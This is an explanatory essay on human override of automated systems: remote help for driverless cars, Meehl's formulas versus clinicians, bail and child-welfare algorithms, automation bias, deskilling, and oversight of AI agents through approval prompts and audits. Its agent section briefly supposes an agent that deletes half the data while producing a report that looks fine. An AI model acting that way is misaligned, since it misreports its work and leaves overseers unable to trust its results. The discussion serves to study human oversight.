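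Researchers at the institute and Siemens used simulations to find the conditions in which a humanoid can stop safely. They built a monitor, PRISM, that warns an operator when the robot may be unable to stop safely, for example as it approaches a conveyor belt with a worker nearby. A robot could use the same information to ask for help before it enters such an area, while it can still wait safely.

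Carrying on makes sense if the next step is easy to undo or if stopping would do more harm. A robot unsure which cup the patient wants can walk to the kitchen while it asks her. If it is helping her out of the bath, it must keep holding her while it waits for an answer.

Driverless taxis use remote human help on a large scale. When one of Waymo's cars meets something it cannot resolve, such as a lane that may be closed, it can send a question to a remote worker, who sees the live view from its cameras. The worker answers or suggests a path, but the car's software keeps driving, so the worker doesn't have to steer over a connection that might lag or fail.

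It also means the car has to handle anything urgent by itself. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the collision in San Francisco, which was too late to keep the car still. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 67 metres in five seconds. Remote assistance is therefore useful mainly for a car that has already stopped or that notices a problem well ahead.

Whether the car should ask depends partly on where it would wait for an answer. Beside a quiet kerb, the penalty for asking might be 5, and the car should ask if its confidence is below 95%. On a railway crossing, where waiting is dangerous, the penalty might be 40, and the car should ask only if its confidence is below 60%. It would be better for the car to ask before driving onto the crossing.

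Remote help also becomes scarce when many cars need it at once. If a company has 1,000 cars, each sends one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds, about eight workers will be busy at any moment. If something unusual makes every car send 20 questions an hour, the company needs about 167 workers. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but many first sent remote staff a request to confirm this, and the backlog left some cars standing in the road. In a case like that, the staff could answer most of the requests with a single instruction to the whole fleet.

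## What happens when people can override

People sometimes override a machine because they think it is wrong, even though it has not prompted them to step in. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema this Friday, because he goes on 90% of Fridays. But he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows this should ignore the formula.

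Meehl accepted that people can notice such things, but he wanted to count how often they are right. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes his answer to a clinician who insists that a patient is different. Meehl said we should look up how often the clinician's guesses came true when she felt this way before, and ignore her if they did so less often than the formula's predictions.

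The formulas have usually won. Recht cites a review of 136 comparisons between people and mechanical rules, in which the rules were clearly more accurate in 46%, people were clearly more accurate in less than 6%, and the two did about equally well in the rest. He thinks this result nearly follows from the way researchers keep score:

1. Researchers give the person and the formula the same data and compare their average scores over many cases.
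2. Nothing in the data distinguishes between cases whose data are identical.
3. So the best forecast for all of those cases is the rate at which the outcome occurs among them.
4. If the future resembles the past, a formula can estimate that rate from past cases.

Suppose that 70% of the prisoners with a certain record stay out of trouble after release. Count the outcome as 1 if a prisoner stays out of trouble and 0 if he doesn't, and let the penalty for a forecast be the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A formula that forecasts 0.7 for all of them gets an average penalty of 0.21. A psychiatrist who forecasts 0.9 for the half he likes and 0.5 for the others gets an average of 0.25, if which prisoners he likes has nothing to do with how they will behave.

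The psychiatrist could do better than the formula if he knew something relevant that it left out, as Glotz's friends do. He might also care about something that the score doesn't measure. Recht points out that doctors and judges often consider benefits that such evaluations leave out, and a judge who shows mercy may agree with the forecast. But someone who overrides a good formula to predict the same outcome more accurately needs information that the formula lacks.

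In 1989, Meehl and the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. A few extra exceptions are enough. If the formula is right about Glotz on 90 of 100 Fridays, and 2 of its 10 mistakes are due to a broken leg, someone who overrides it only on those 2 Fridays is right on 92. If she also overrides it on 8 ordinary Fridays because he sounded tired, she is right on only about 85. When there are two options and both mistakes are equally bad, overriding helps only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases people override.

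### Merchants and judges

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants at a car parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77% when they overrode a data-driven tool. However, the overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, and lowered it for mature and declining ones. This fits Meehl's example. A new part has a short sales history, so a merchant who talks to mechanics may know things that the tool doesn't. She is less likely to know more than the tool about a part that has sold steadily for ten years.

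A later experiment had a better result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. This raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the algorithm. It is sensible to think that correcting a machine's inputs works better than correcting its decisions, although the two experiments don't prove it because they tested different tools. A merchant who hears that a rival shop is closing can raise the forecast, and the algorithm can still work out how many brake pads to order.

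Judges who set bail have a harder job, and their decisions are harder for researchers to check because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed statistical methods for this problem and applied them to judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. There was some evidence that, compared with the others, these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events.

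Letting every judge override the algorithm would therefore preserve many bad decisions, while letting none do so would lose the good ones. A court could instead track how each judge's overrides turn out and show her the results. This works better for bail than for sentencing, because later events can show whether at least some of a judge's predictions were right, but not whether a sentence was deserved.

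### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a program to help the staff of its child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. The program used official records to predict how likely the children were to be placed outside their home or to be the subject of another report, and it turned these predictions into a score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for placement outside the home was 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

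The county later discovered that some database queries were wrongly returning zeros, so the program had sometimes shown staff the wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study whether people notice when a machine is wrong. They found that staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

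A fuller analysis by the same researchers, published under the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), examined 12,680 reports from before the program's introduction and 10,946 from after. Staff took some account of the program. They investigated 77% of the reports that deserved its highest warning, up from 65% before its introduction, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. But when the fault hid a warning that should have appeared, they investigated about as often as when the warning was visible.

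These extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Investigated families whose scores were too low were more likely to receive services, or to have an old case reopened, than comparable families with correct scores. Staff did less well when the program showed a warning by mistake. They investigated more of those reports, and fewer of the investigations seem to have been needed, but 41 reports are too few to be sure.

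The fault did not affect reports at random, so the families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. Most of the reports with hidden warnings also had fairly high scores, which makes the staff's achievement less remarkable. Even so, this is good evidence that people can correct a machine in unusual cases. Besides seeing the score, the staff had heard about the call and could look up the correct records. Many had also done the job before the program was introduced. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people who learned the job with the program would do as well.

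The study is less informative about ordinary cases, because it doesn't show how often staff were right to depart from a correct score. It does show that staff reduced racial differences in which reports were selected. The program alone would have selected 66% of the reports involving Black children and 51% of the others, while the staff selected 62% and 53%. This smaller gap was about the same as before the program was introduced. Staff narrowed the gap by using other information, since they were no more likely to override scores for one group than for the other.

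Staff in Douglas County, Colorado, paid less attention to a similar program. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues read transcripts of meetings about 207 reports of maltreatment. Randomly chosen teams could see a risk score. They ignored mid-range scores but noticed very high or low ones. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said that the program relied too much on old records and didn't account for context. The researchers found only two instances of staff changing a decision because of a high score.

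The staff were saying, in effect, that they knew something important about these families that the program didn't. They may often have been right, since a program can't hear a teacher's tone of voice on the telephone. But the transcripts don't show how often, and a person who reacts too strongly to a teacher's tone would give the same explanation. To find out, the county would have to track what happened to these families and compare it with the staff's and the program's predictions.

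### When people should have the last word

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

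On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The results varied widely between tasks. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse by 0.54 where the AI was better.

Two tasks from the same research team illustrate this:

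| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when the AI has made a mistake. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, although designers often hope that explanations will help people see when to disagree.

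AI systems have improved enormously since these experiments. If the pattern still holds, people's overrides will now do harm in many tasks where they used to help, because the AI is now better at those tasks than they are. But the experiments mostly report averages across all cases, so they can't show whether people did better in the unusual ones. In the two tasks above, the people and the AI also judged the same reviews and pictures, so the people had little chance to find important information that the AI lacked. The hotline staff could look for such information by telephone and in a database.

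### Following a machine that is wrong

People may also fail to override when they should. In a simulated engine fire, pilots used an automated checklist that listed the wrong engine to shut down, and 75% shut it down even though other instruments contradicted the checklist. Only 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses this and other experiments to distinguish two kinds of automation bias.

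In weak automation bias, people don't look at the evidence that contradicts the machine. In one experiment, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. Compared with no advice, incorrect advice in simple cases led to 65.8% more wrong prescriptions of the kind it encouraged and 33.3% more failures to notice a problem, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have revealed the mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues consider weak automation bias a form of negligence if people had a reasonable chance to check. An operator with ten seconds to examine each case is not biased in this sense, because the evidence isn't really accessible to her.

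In strong automation bias, people see the evidence but follow the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI. They replaced their own estimate with the AI's in 67 of 560 cases, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse.

One could object that the experts had good reason to defer to the system. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether trust is excessive depends on the system's reliability, not its users' confidence. That is right, but it doesn't settle much here. If five more of the 67 changes had turned out well, following the AI would have helped more often than it hurt. The experts also couldn't tell in advance which changes would be mistakes, so it is unfair to count the 38 failures as bias and the 29 successes as good judgment.

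A trust game provides clearer evidence. Participants saw a partner's earlier choices, then decided whether to cooperate. Among those who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as coming from a human expert.

Robots can have this influence too. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half had just watched it get lost on the way to the room. In later trials, the robot pointed people to a dark room with no visible exit, and most still did not leave the way they had come in. They may have assumed that the robot knew of an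 exit they hadn't seen, but those who had seen it get lost had much less reason to think so.

A hospital can reduce weak bias by giving staff more time and putting the contrary evidence where they will see it. This won't help with strong bias, where someone has already seen the evidence and trusts the machine more. Jovchevski and colleagues propose tools that prompt people to reflect, or give them reasons to doubt the machine's answer, before they accept it.

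Some people follow a machine to protect themselves. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. So the judges were not simply learning more about the defendants. Albright thinks a mistake harms judges less when they can share the blame with the algorithm that made the recommendation.

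Blame can also make judges harsher. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed. Training on automation bias would do little for these judges, because they seem to be acting in their own interests.

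### Losing the skill to intervene

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, but they leave people to handle the parts they couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest. Operators who rarely control the process by hand also lose practice and know less about its current state. Better automation therefore leaves them less prepared when it fails.

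Doctors may lose skill within months of starting to use AI. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. When these doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they started using AI. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors to use AI at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. Patients may still be better off overall if the AI improves detection enough when it is in use. But the fall is a concern for hospitals that rely on doctors to notice the AI's mistakes.

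The same problem affects people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on a user's behalf. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents erodes the attention and skill it requires. Agents often ask users to approve actions. After many harmless requests, users get "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper cites research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

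This complicates the case against fully autonomous agents that Mitchell and Ghosh helped make in 2025, because that case relied on people keeping some control. Both positions can be right, since full autonomy may be too dangerous and a button marked "approve" may still be a poor way to avoid it. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to check properly, checking them all takes its user an hour and forty minutes. Most people will soon find a faster way to handle the requests, and approving everything is the fastest.

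*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence about lost skill comes from other kinds of automation or from short studies of chatbots. It doesn't measure how much worse people get at supervising agents over a year. The evidence that people approve requests too readily is stronger than the evidence that this permanently damages their thinking.

### The case for removing the override

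If people override a machine too often when it is right and too rarely when it is wrong, it may be better not to let them override it at all. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that overreliance can erode people's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. An override that nobody uses well may also do harm, because it reassures regulators and lets the manufacturer blame someone else.

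In 2017, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, of Monash University in Australia, took this line further than Moor's example of a car whose passengers cannot overrule it. They argued that the law should eventually forbid people to drive. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People should not impose a serious risk on others if they can easily avoid doing so.
2. Once driverless cars endanger other people less than human drivers do, anyone who drives herself imposes such a risk.
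3. The law already forbids drunk driving for this reason, and next to a safe driverless car, a sober human driver is like a drunk robot.
4. So once driverless cars reach that point, driving by hand should be illegal.

Sparrow and Howard applied the same standard to manufacturers. They thought it unethical to sell driverless cars as long as the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. They also expected cars to be dangerous if they rely on ordinary people to supervise them.

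Drunk-driving laws apply even to people who drive unusually well after three glasses of wine, which weakens a careful driver's objection that she is much safer than average. The word "easily" in the first premise is a bigger problem for the argument. Someone in a city full of driverless taxis can give up driving without much hardship, but a farmer whose roads no company has mapped could no longer get to a hospital. Waymo's record makes the second premise plausible for the city streets where its cars run, but not yet for the freeways California barred them from.

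The argument also does not support a ban on all overrides, because it is about people who drive, and a passenger who presses a button to make the car pull over is not driving. If such requests caused crashes, that would be a reason to restrict them too, but showing this would take separate evidence.

Many of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system that takes control if it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does nothing. It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control. A conscious pilot can override it, but it has saved several pilots who had fainted during hard turns. Its designers set it to act at almost the last moment, when a pilot who was awake and aware of the danger would already have acted, so it seldom interferes with deliberate low flying.

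A manufacturer can leave an override in place and still make it almost useless, as Boeing did with its 737 MAX airliner. In October 2018 and March 2019, software on two of these aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor on each plane was giving false readings. The pilots tried to counteract the software but failed, and 346 people died. Switches in the cockpit could cut off the motor that the software used, but the first crew's manuals had not described the software. The second crew used the switches, but then couldn't move the controls by hand because the plane was flying too fast.

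The F-16 system is easier to defend than a general rule that the more accurate party should always have control. It responds to one danger, when the pilot has almost certainly made a mistake or lost consciousness. A machine that overruled pilots whenever it calculated that another route was better would be much harder to defend.

### Better ways to override

An organisation can allow overrides only in defined cases. The car-parts retailer, for example, could let merchants override the tool only for products whose sales are still growing. Such a list will miss some unforeseen situations, so it also helps to restrict overrides that add risk more than those that reduce it. Anyone near a robot arm should be able to stop it, but only trained staff should be able to make it move faster than its program allows. This approach works only when stopping is safe.

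An organisation can also ask people to give a reason when they override. "He has a broken leg" is a good reason because it names a fact that the formula lacks, whereas "I have a feeling about this one" leaves nothing to check. A record of reasons would let the organisation carry out Meehl's test and find out which kinds tend to be right. Asking for reasons would rule out some good hunches, since an experienced nurse may sense that something is wrong before she can say what it is. She should at least be able to delay the machine while she looks.

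Requiring reasons only when people disagree with a program makes it easier to agree. In Allegheny County, staff needed approval to reject the program's highest warnings, and they seem to have followed mistaken warnings too often. Jovchevski and colleagues describe similar pressure on American doctors, who can be flagged as "overprescribers" if they prescribe against the advice of a program called NarxCare. It would be fairer to ask for reasons for a random sample of agreements too, so that even someone who has approved 300 recommendations in a row occasionally has to explain one.

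Training is expensive, and Bainbridge thought that the most successful automation might need the most of it, because operators get so little practice in dealing with failures. If a machine makes one mistake in 10,000 cases and an overseer checks 50 cases a day, she will see a mistake about once in 200 working days. Airports handle this problem well by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many weapons they miss. A hospital could do the same with false recommendations, as long as the system revealed each one before anybody acted on it.

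Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue, and preserve their skill at the underlying work. They also want developers to add pauses at important points. People could also reach their own decision before they see the machine's, so that its answer doesn't anchor theirs. Fogliato and colleagues report that experiments on this have had mixed results.

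For some tasks, it may be better to give people a vote than a veto. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and machines made different mistakes that tended to cancel out. If one doctor can overrule everyone else, the other opinions can't offset her mistakes. But a vote requires time and several independent opinions, so it suits a difficult diagnosis much better than a car approaching a junction.

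People can also do most of their checking afterwards, when nobody has to hurry. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats auditing afterwards as one of three ways to oversee AI agents, along with monitoring them as they work and steering them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors from its results alone. For example, a report may look fine even if the agent deleted half the data while writing it. Reviewers therefore need a record of what the agent did.

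Reviewing an agent's actions afterward is too late to prevent serious harm that nobody can undo. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a talk summary from Oregon State University, says that people must be able to constrain an agent's actions and intervene before small mistakes become serious failures. An agent could therefore rearrange files freely and let its user check the changes in the evening, provided it kept copies, but it would have to ask before sending money abroad. The user might read these requests if there were two a day instead of 200.

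The care robot should likewise obey at once when the patient tells it to keep the drawer locked, but not when she asks for a second tablet. She may feel worse than usual and know something the robot doesn't, or she may have forgotten the first tablet. The robot should keep the drawer locked and call the pharmacist, who can ask her which it is.
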